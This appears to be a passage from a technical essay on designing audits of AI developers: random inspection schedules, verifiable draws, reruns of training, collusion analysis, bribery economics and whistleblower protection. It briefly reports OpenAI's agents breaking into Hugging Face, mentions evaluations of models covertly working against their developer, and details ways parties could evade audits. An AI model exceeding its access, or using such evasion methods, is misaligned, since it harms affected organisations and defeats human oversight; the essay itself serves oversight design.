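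A cloud company could also mislead auditors by showing the same 1,000 chips to one developer's auditor in the morning and another's in the afternoon, while a different 1,000 do undeclared work. To prevent this, auditors should use one register of serial numbers for all developers and compare which chips each of them has seen.

Undeclared requests on a declared chip are harder to spot, but rounding may reveal them. The number of requests a chip handles together affects the last digits of each answer, so a hidden request can change those digits in the answers to declared requests. But Cankaya sometimes found identical results for neighbouring numbers of requests, such as four and five. When a model was reading a text of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of other requests made no difference.

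### Finding the first step on which two services disagree

An auditor without enough chips of her own can pay outside services to rerun the segments. If she hires two and their results differ, she has to find out which is wrong without repeating all the work.

Refereed delegation does this by finding the first point at which the two computations differ. *Verde* (2025) applies it to AI models. Suppose two services each train a model for 100,000 steps, starting from the same weights, and commit to a hash of their result after every step. A referee could use the hashes as follows:

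1. Compare the two hashes for step 50,000. If they match, the first difference comes later, and if they don't, it comes at that step or earlier.
2. Keep halving the remaining range. After about 17 comparisons, the referee has found the first step on which the services disagree, say step 61,204.
3. Search within that step for the first operation, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers, on which they disagree.
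4. Repeat that one operation and see which service got it right.

Both services start the first operation on which they disagree with the same numbers, because they agreed on everything before it. The referee needs only enough computing power for that one operation, and if at least one service is honest, the referee will accept its result. Honest services should use the same settings so that their results match exactly. Otherwise, the referee will waste time on rounding differences.

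The method fails if all the services collude. If they report the same false result, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. Even if they report different false results, the referee exposes all but one of the services and accepts the remaining one's false result.

Adding more services helps only if they are independent. If three services each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1%. If the same company owns all three, the chance is still 10%. The low-trust system reduces this problem by using machines built by rival countries, which have little reason to help each other cheat. But services in one country's audit market may share owners, software or customers, and the developer could be the biggest customer of all three.

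The auditor should therefore draw the services at random for each job, keep their names from the developer, and pay them from a fund the developer doesn't control. Contracts that reward a service for exposing the others can also help. Even when the services agree, the regulator can recompute a random sample of the results on its own machine. If the services have colluded on 20 of 1,000 results, recomputing 50 gives the regulator about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

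## Testing the design against collusion

A scheme can have a fair draw, a secret calendar and well-paid auditors and still fail because two of the parties collude. Designers can find such weaknesses by listing everyone the scheme depends on, then writing down what each party, each pair and each larger group could foresee, influence, hide or block. Five parties make 31 combinations, which can be worked through in an afternoon.

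As an example, take a scheme with these parts:

- The developer commits to its records within minutes.
- The auditor's verifiable random function picks the days for visits, two days ahead, from drand's public values.
- Samples of records come from a later drand value combined with secret numbers from the developer, the auditor and the regulator. If the developer withholds its number, that counts as a failed check, and outside holders can recover the other two.
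- The regulator assigns the auditor by lot, and its own staff repeat a random fifth of her checks.
- Two outside services rerun segments of training.

In the table, "computing operators" are the data centres and the two rerun services. The rows for groups list only what the members gain by working together.

| Who colludes | Foresee | Steer | Hide | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | What goes on the list | Work it never declared | A visit, at the price of the penalty for refusing |
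| Auditor | Visits, two days ahead | Nothing, once she has registered her key | Findings that no backcheck repeats | A visit, but her proof shows that one was due |
| Regulator | Nothing | The weights, and which audit firms are eligible | Violations, by not acting on them | Penalties |
| 11 of 21 beacon operators | Beacon values, but not visits | Nothing | Nothing | New draws, until the network recovers |
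| Computing operators | Visits that need their help | Nothing | Undeclared chips, or errors in reruns | Entry to a site |
| Developer and auditor | The developer learns of visits two days ahead, or further if it has her key | Nothing more | Evidence removed before a visit | Nothing more |
| Developer and regulator | Nothing more | The weights, in the developer's favour | Any violation, even after the auditor reports it | Nothing more |
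| Developer and computing operators | The developer hears of preparations | Nothing more | A whole data centre, or false training records | Entry, with a plausible excuse |
| Developer, auditor and 11 beacon operators | Years of visits | The visit days, if she picks her key after seeing future values | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Developer, auditor and regulator | Nothing more | Nothing more | Every finding, including the backchecks | Nothing more |

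The developer needs only one partner to defeat this scheme, either a data-centre owner who keeps a site off the list or a regulator that never imposes a penalty. Neither pair has to tamper with the random draw, so inspectors could arrive on provably random days for years without any effect. The developer may not need a partner at all if it can buy chips and electricity without the sellers' records reaching the auditor.

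By contrast, the developer and 11 beacon operators gain almost nothing by colluding, because they lack the auditor's key and the other parties' secret numbers. Raising the beacon's threshold from 11 to 15 would therefore take effort and leave the scheme as weak as before. Comparing chip deliveries with the list of sites would help more, as would letting a second public body impose penalties. After each change, the designers should fill in the table again, because someone could also corrupt the new body or supplier.

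The table covers groups that want to help the developer. The auditor and the regulator could also collude against the developer by inventing a violation and confirming it in a backcheck. The developer therefore needs its own copy of the evidence and a right of appeal.

### Why counting auditors misleads

As with the services that rerun training, a second auditor helps only if she is independent of the first. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being corrupt, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a violation. Both are corrupt in 4% of cases if they are independent, but in 20% if they share an owner who takes the bribes.

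Most real pairs lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared client corrupts every auditor it hires, and that otherwise each auditor has about an 11% chance of becoming corrupt independently. Each auditor still has a 20% chance of being corrupt, but the chance that all of them are corrupt never drops below 10%, however many auditors the regulator adds.

| Number of auditors | All corrupt, if independent | All corrupt, with the shared client | All corrupt, with one corrupt owner |
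|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may provide less protection than their number suggests, because they share a client and do different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Many particular claims may therefore have only one evaluator checking them.

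Staff and clients overlap across the field too. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face, it contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another evaluator, and has since hired him. None of this suggests that anyone is corrupt, but a small group of people who have worked together will tend to miss the same things. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation, but an evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to get access.

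Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. A regulator could use the disclosures to chart each firm's owners, clients, suppliers and former employers, and decline to count linked firms as independent of each other.

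### When a bribe is not worth paying

The standard economic theory of such deals comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper behind a 1986 article. Tirole studies an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker, and argues that coalitions between the people being managed can greatly reduce how well an organisation works. In his model, the supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the worker and sometimes finds nothing. She can hide evidence by claiming to have found nothing, but she can't forge it, so the worker will pay her to hide evidence that would hurt him.

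The same reasoning gives a condition for audits. Suppose the auditor has found a violation, and a report would cost the developer L in fines and lost contracts. If it bribes her, there is a chance x that someone exposes the deal, and then it loses L anyway plus an extra penalty G for bribery. The most it will pay is

L − x × (L + G)

The auditor gives up any reward R for reporting the violation and risks a penalty F, so the least she will accept is

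R + x × F

No bribe suits both of them if the least she will accept is more than the most it will pay, which means

R + x × (L + F + G) > L

Suppose L is $10 million, F is $1 million and G is $9 million. If she hides one finding, a backcheck of a fifth of her work has a 20% chance of exposing her. The second term is then $4 million, so only a reward of more than $6 million would prevent a deal. If she has to hide five findings out of 50, the chance of exposure is about 69%, the second term is almost $14 million, and no reward is necessary. Bribery is therefore mainly a danger when hiding one finding is enough.

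Raising L, the penalty for violations, discourages the developer from breaking the rules, but it also raises the bribe the developer will offer if caught. If L rises to $100 million and nothing else changes, the condition requires a reward of more than $78 million. The penalty for bribery, G, therefore has to rise with L. With a 20% chance of exposure and no reward, G has to be about four times L.

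Rewarding auditors for finding violations would normally encourage false alarms, and an auditor who can invent evidence can also threaten to use it unless the developer pays. Tirole's model avoids both problems because the evidence in it can't be forged. Some AI evidence is nearly as hard to forge, such as a file that doesn't match the hash the developer published. Rewarding that kind of finding is fairly safe, but rewarding an auditor for concluding that a safety culture is poor would be risky.

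A developer can also bribe an auditor before she has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what she found from paying her to stop looking. The second bribe is cheaper because she also saves the effort of searching. If a proper search costs her $50,000 and turns up a violation one time in ten, her reward per violation has to be $500,000 higher to cover the cost of searching. Paying her separately for the search solves this only if somebody checks that she did it.

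Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), whom *A theory of informative red tape* lists among the economists who developed Tirole's model further, added an external auditor to check the internal one. A second auditor raises x in the condition above, but only to the extent that she is independent of the first. Suppose the backcheck has a 20% chance of exposing the bribe if the backchecker is honest. With no reward and L at $10 million, F and G together must exceed $40 million. If one backchecker in five is corrupt, regardless of whether the first auditor is, x falls to 16% and the threshold rises to $52.5 million. The threshold is $115 million if the backchecker is corrupt in 60% of the cases where the first auditor is, and no penalty is large enough if she is corrupt in all of them.

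These calculations assume that the bribe is cash and that everyone can pay the penalties. An individual auditor can't pay $40 million, so most of the penalty has to fall on her firm and the developer. As the KPMG leak showed, the hope of a job can also persuade someone to collude without any payment.

### Contracts that make colluders betray each other

A contract can make each colluder afraid of the other, instead of making a bribe too expensive. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents contracts for a client who pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. An audit could use these contracts with the services that rerun training. They address a gap in refereed delegation, which fails when all the services give the same false answer.

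Under the first contract, the Prisoner's contract, each service pays a deposit before starting. If the answers match, each service receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and any service that cheated loses its deposit. If only one cheated, the honest one receives the other's deposit, minus the cost of the recomputation.

Suppose the fee is $100,000, doing the work costs $60,000, the recomputation costs $250,000 and the deposit is $400,000. If both services are honest, each makes $40,000. If both skip the work and agree on a false answer, each makes $100,000. But a service that expects the other to lie can make $190,000 by telling the truth, so neither can rely on the other to collude. The deposit has this effect whenever it is larger than the cost of the work plus the cost of the recomputation.

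The services can get around it with a secret contract of their own, which Dong and colleagues call the Colluder's contract. The service that proposes the deal pays the other a small bribe, here $20,000, and both put up a second deposit, here $600,000, that a service loses if it tells the truth. This makes lying the best choice for both.

The proposed defense is a Traitor's contract, which rewards a service for reporting the deal while pretending to go along with it. The second service, acting as the traitor, waits until the first has signed the secret contract, tells the client, and only then signs. It gives the agreed false answer in public and the correct one to the client in private. The third party recomputes the job and finds that both services lied. The client then compensates the traitor for its loss and pays it a reward, and the traitor also keeps the bribe and its second deposit.

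| What the services do (payoffs in thousands of dollars) | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 40 | 40 |
| First lies, second tells the truth | −400 | 190 |
| Both tell the same lie | 100 | 100 |
| Both tell the same lie under a secret contract | 80 | 120 |
| Second breaks the secret contract by telling the truth | 200 | −410 |
| Second goes along with the secret contract but reports it | −420 | 210 |

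The second service earns more by reporting the deal than by staying loyal, so the first would expect to lose $420,000 by proposing it and never does. A service that falsely reports a deal loses the $250,000 cost of the recomputation, which discourages false accusations. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome for services that care only about money and think everything through.

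The proof assumes that the services receive no money from outside, but a developer under audit has a strong reason to pay them. In the example, it could keep the second service loyal by promising a little over $90,000 if the lie succeeds. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit until it outweighs any such payment. If the developer were willing to pay $10 million, the deposit would have to be more than $10.3 million for a job that pays $100,000, and few services would accept that. The contracts therefore protect well against services that want to save themselves work, but poorly against bribes from a rich developer. Keeping the services' names from the developer is a better defence against bribery.

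Repeated work can also restore collusion, a problem the researchers leave for later. Suppose the same two services work together every month, without a secret contract, and each lies for as long as the other does. A service that betrays the other earns $190,000 once and $40,000 a month afterwards, while one that stays loyal earns $100,000 a month. Staying loyal earns more if the chance of another job together is always above 60%. If the auditor instead draws two services at random from ten for each job, a given pair will work together only once in 45 jobs on average, so a promise to cooperate next time is worth much less.

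These contracts treat every wrong answer as cheating, so an honest service could lose $400,000 over a rounding difference unless both services use the same settings. The client also has to be honest. A corrupt auditor in that role could ignore a report of collusion, so the regulator should be the client.

Refereed delegation could make the deposits smaller. Since the traitor submits a correct answer as well as the false one, a referee can find the first step where the two differ instead of repeating the whole job. If this check costs $5,000 instead of $250,000, a deposit of just over $65,000 is enough when no outside party is funding the collusion.

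### Rewarding insiders and forgiving the first to confess

Collusion usually involves more people than the two who agreed to it. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden training run, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance drops to 18%. The same fear affects all 20 at once, so adding more witnesses doesn't make up for it.

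A reward has to be large to persuade well-paid staff to report. An engineer who earns $800,000 a year and expects reporting to put her out of work for three years stands to lose $2.4 million. If she thinks her report has an even chance of succeeding, the reward has to be more than $4.8 million. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a share of it would be far too small, and the money would have to come from a levy on developers or from much larger penalties. Legal protection is cheaper because it reduces the loss that the reward has to cover.

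The evidence that rewards work comes from other industries. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where these rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

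Leniency is aimed at people who took part in the collusion. Competition authorities in many countries forgive the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested the effect of this policy on 20 years of American cases. The results were consistent with leniency helping the authorities find cartels and deter new ones. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can count the cartels that were never found.

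An audit scheme could offer the same deal to a bribed auditor or a data-centre manager who kept a site off the list. As in the Traitor's contract, only the first to come forward should benefit, because forgiving everyone removes the reason to hurry. A developer that confesses first should escape the penalty for bribery but not for the original violation. Otherwise it could break the rules, bribe the auditor, and avoid both penalties by confessing when discovery looked likely.

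### The dismissals at OpenAI

Protection for insiders became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

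Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired linked their firing to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier.

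OpenAI said it fired the three for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had found more than their open letter described. The company told NPR, KJZZ's source, that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. It hasn't published details. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

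On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The public record doesn't settle which side is right. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to break with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The effect on other staff doesn't depend on what OpenAI intended, though. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups, and Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

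The November agreements also limit how evaluators can use what staff tell them. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That is a useful safeguard, but an employee who is the only witness may decide speaking up isn't worth the risk.

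Letting staff and auditors talk however they like can't solve this. A developer has an interest in protecting its model designs, and people can use a private chat with disappearing messages to leak the date of the next inspection as easily as to warn about an unsafe model. Korbak himself wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with auditors.

One solution is a recorded channel that the developer can't read. Staff could use it to tell the auditor anything within the scope of the audit, and an independent body would keep the encrypted record. If the developer suspected a leak, it could ask the independent body to examine the messages instead of searching people's phones. Before dismissing anyone who had used the channel in the past year, the developer would have to give the body its reasons in writing. The body would see only who had used the channel and whether the reasons held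 up, and the developer would never learn from it who had spoken to the auditor.

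## One year's schedule worked through, with the checks an outsider can run

The schedule below is for an invented developer that has three data centres and works 250 days in 2028, the first year of the Illinois audits. Its Illinois audit takes place on an agreed date and covers its governance and all three sites. The random visits are in addition to that audit.

| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
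| Declarations | Each evening the developer publishes one hash covering the day's records, and their number | It has to make any false entry before it knows what the auditor will open |
| Daily draw | A 4% chance each working day, which the auditor computes two working days ahead with a verifiable random function | No day is safe, and she has time to assemble a team |
| Site draw | One site of the three, with equal chances | The developer chooses where to break a rule, and would choose the site with the lowest chance |
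| Auditor | The regulator draws one of four firms, for three years | A lenient firm can't win its next contract by pleasing the developer |
| Notice | Two hours from the notice to the first open record | Guards can check a standing list of names, but a large training run is hard to hide |
| Visit | Three inspectors for three days, who open 17 random records and any others they choose | The random records allow comparisons over time |
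| Challenges | The auditor holds two in reserve | The average wait for a random visit is 25 working days, too long after a serious tip |

A pool of four firms is realistic, since ITPro reports that OpenAI signed four evaluators for the first phase of its outside assessments. The three days come from Boyer and colleagues, who assumed three-day visits to an enrichment plant inspected ten times a year.

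The 17 records come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing individual components and experiments inside AI developers. If a quarter of the items are faulty, a random sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is 16% per visit and 82% over ten visits. Under the proposal, auditors can pick most items by judgement but should choose some at random to track trends.

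The contract also has to specify how much access inspectors get to the models' internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one could see. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's answer to a different question as the real one. More queries and computing power helped more than access did when the task was to measure unequal treatment of two groups. Both results come from small classifiers the researchers built themselves, so they are only a rough guide to large models.

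### What the schedule catches

The expected number of visits is 250 × 0.04 = 10. The standard deviation is the square root of 250 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 3.1. Most years will therefore have between 4 and 16 visits.

Suppose the developer breaks a rule at all three sites for 20 working days. The chance that no visit starts in that period is 0.96^20, or 44%, so the chance of at least one visit is 56%. If inspectors notice the violation on only 70% of visits, the daily chance of discovery falls from 4% to 2.8%, and the chance of discovery over the 20 days falls to 43%.

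A developer that confines the violation to one site does much better, because two visits in three go elsewhere.

| Violation lasting 20 working days | Meets a visit | Inspectors notice it |
|---|---|---|
| At all three sites | 56% | 43% |
| At one site, with equal chances for each site | 24% | 17% |
| At one site, if that site gets only a fifth of the visits | 15% | 11% |
| At one site, if inspectors go to all three on each chosen day | 56% | 43% |

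With a 43% chance of discovery, the developer has a reason to comply if its loss from getting caught would be more than about 1.3 times its gain from an undetected violation. At 17%, the loss has to be almost five times the gain.

Visiting all three sites at once closes this gap and stops the developer from moving a job out of the inspectors' way, but it triples the number of site visits. An easier measure is to draw the 17 records from all three sites on every visit, but that helps only with violations that leave a record. There is about a 10% chance that at least one site gets no random visit all year, which is one reason the announced audit should cover every site.

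More visits also raise the chance of a false accusation. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer on 2% of visits, ten visits in a year give an 18% chance of at least one false accusation. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem for a market in which strangers sell AI computing and auditors confiscate a cheat's unpaid earnings. In its model, no audit rate will both deter cheats and be bearable for honest sellers unless false alarms are rare enough compared with correct detections. Auditors should therefore measure their false-alarm rate before increasing the number of visits.

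### What it costs

Brundage and colleagues price audits as a whole rather than by the day, at $300,000–$600,000 for their lowest assurance level. If such an audit occupies three people for 50 working days, it costs $2,000–$4,000 per person per day.

Ten visits take 90 person-days on site, which at that rate costs $180,000–$360,000. But the inspectors also have to be free whenever the draw picks a day. Suppose the audit firm keeps a team of three available all year and shares it between two developers with the same schedule. Visits to the two developers would clash on about 2% of days, and the firm would then have to find a second team. Each developer pays for half the team's year, or 375 person-days, which comes to $750,000–$1.5 million. This covers visits, reports and challenges, although the inspectors spend only about a quarter of that time on site.

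Backchecks add a fifth to the cost, and the announced audit adds $1 million or more if it reaches the second assurance level. The total is then roughly $2–3 million a year, not counting the cost of rerunning any training. The day rate relies on a guess about staffing and the published prices are rough, so the actual figure could easily be double or half that.

### The public record of draws

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a good template for such a record. Each year it picks ten volunteers at random for the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how to do this so that anyone can check the result. The organiser first publishes a numbered list of volunteers, then announces the exact selection rule and which future lottery draws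 will supply the random numbers. After the lotteries, the organiser publishes the result with its workings and allows about a week for others to repeat the calculation.

Eastlake's example has 25 volunteers. Hashing the lottery results gives a very large number, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 25. Adding one gives 17, so volunteer 17 gets the first place. Dividing a second hash by 24 selects the next volunteer from the 24 who are left.

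Eastlake also advises keeping a name on the list if the person's eligibility is still uncertain when the organiser publishes it, and not renumbering the list afterwards. If the draw picks an ineligible person, the organiser skips that name and takes the next one the rule produces. Deleting a name would change the length of the list and could change every selection.

American election officials keep similar records. The Colorado Secretary of State announced the 2025 dice throw a week ahead in *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025). In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed and names the program that uses it to draw a sample from the list of ballots, so observers can reproduce the selection.

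For the invented developer, the record would look like this:

| When | Who publishes | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2027 | Regulator | The numbered list of audit firms, the selection program, and the time and place of a dice throw |
| 15 November | Regulator | The dice result, the chosen firm and the workings, with a week for objections |
| 1 December | Regulator | The numbered list of sites, the 4% rate, the program for daily draws, and the serial number of the drand value for each working day |
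| 1 December | Auditor | Her public key |
| Every evening in 2028 | Developer | The hash of the day's records, and their number |
| Ten days after each quarter | Auditor | A result and proof for every working day, the times of all visits, the number of challenges, and the numbers used to draw records |
| Ten days after each quarter | Developer | Its own signed list of visits |

An outsider could then check 14 March 2028 as follows:

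1. Download the drand value with the serial number that the regulator assigned to that day, and check its signature.
2. Join it to the date and the developer's name exactly as the program does, and use the auditor's public key to check her proof.
3. Read the first number from her result. If it is 318, it falls below 400 on the scale from 0 to 9,999, so a visit was due.
4. Read the second number. If it is 7,405, dividing by three leaves a remainder of 1. Counting from 0, that is the second site on the list.
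5. Look for a visit to that site on both signed lists.

A computer can repeat this for the whole quarter in moments. The outsider should also count the proofs to make sure no day is missing. Lin and Zhang have a similar rule, under which a job with a missing receipt goes to a dispute process instead of being treated as a job that wasn't drawn.

The dates have to stay out of the record until the visits are over. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports to a regulator 12 times and faces four audits at random times. When the company knew the times, it reported honestly for those four and overstated its results by five percentage points in the other eight, so the auditor found no discrepancy. The company could no longer avoid detection this way once the times were private.

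Quarterly publication protects a whistleblower for at most about three months, because the developer can then compare the proofs with its visitor log. The regulator should receive the proofs daily, so that the auditor can't skip visits for a whole quarter unnoticed.

Recomputation won't reveal a visit that never took place if the auditor and the developer both sign for it. To catch this, the regulator can check some of the recorded visits against the data centre's door logs, or ask the backcheckers whether the first team was there.

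### Statistical tests of a schedule

Someone who has only the visit dates can still check whether they look random. In an honest draw, the chance that a given period of 60 working days has no visits is 0.96^60, or about 9%. A whole year without a visit has a chance of about 4 in 100,000, so it would be strong evidence of manipulation or a broken program.

The 9% applies only if the critic picked the 60 days beforehand. The chance of a 60-day gap somewhere in the year is about 61%, so a critic who searches the calendar for one will usually find it. Burnat and Davidson correct for repeated tests by dividing the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. A critic who examines four quarters and accepts a 5% overall risk of a false alarm can allow only 1.25% for each quarter. An honest draw leaves a given 60 days empty 9% of the time, so an empty quarter can't count as evidence by this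 standard.

Counting visits over the whole year works slightly better. An honest draw produces four or fewer visits about 2.7% of the time, so a critic might treat such a low count as suspicious. But if the auditor secretly skipped half the visits, the count would be that low only 44% of the time. Over three years, a similar test would catch her about nine times in ten, but her term would be over by then.

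Recomputing the schedule would reveal the first visit the auditor skipped. It would also reveal whether she had moved visits to days that suit the developer, which counting the visits can't detect.

A leaked schedule still passes recomputation, so statistics are more useful for finding leaks. Suppose the developer's logs show changes to safety settings on one day in ten, including the day before four of the year's ten visits. The chance of at least four such matches by coincidence is about 1.3%. The regulator could run this test every year from the committed logs. A positive result would justify an investigation but not a penalty, since the changes may have innocent causes.

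### A checklist for judging a scheme

The checklist covers the inspection and its consequences as well as the draw, because a fair draw can't make up for a weak inspection. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

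| Question | Reject the scheme if the answer is |
|---|---|
| When does the developer fix the list of sites, models and records? | After it knows, or could know, the random value |
| What would reveal a site or model missing from the list? | Only the developer's own word |
| Who can foresee visits, and how far ahead? | One person can see the whole year |
| What happens if someone withholds a number or loses a key? | The parties draw again |
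| Can an outsider recompute the result for every day, including days without a visit? | No, or only for the days when visits took place |
| What is the chance of catching a short violation at a single site? | Nobody has worked it out |
| How long after the notice does the auditor open the first record? | Long enough to hide the violation, or the contract doesn't say |
| Who decides what the auditor may ask, examine and report? | The developer, with no appeal |
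| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer, which can replace her after a bad report |
| Who repeats a sample of her work? | Nobody, or a firm whose work she also checks |
| How often do the checks accuse an honest developer? | Nobody has measured it |
| What follows a refusal or a confirmed violation? | A penalty smaller than the gain, or nothing unless the regulator chooses to act |
| Which pairs of parties could defeat the scheme together? | "None", or the designers haven't listed them |
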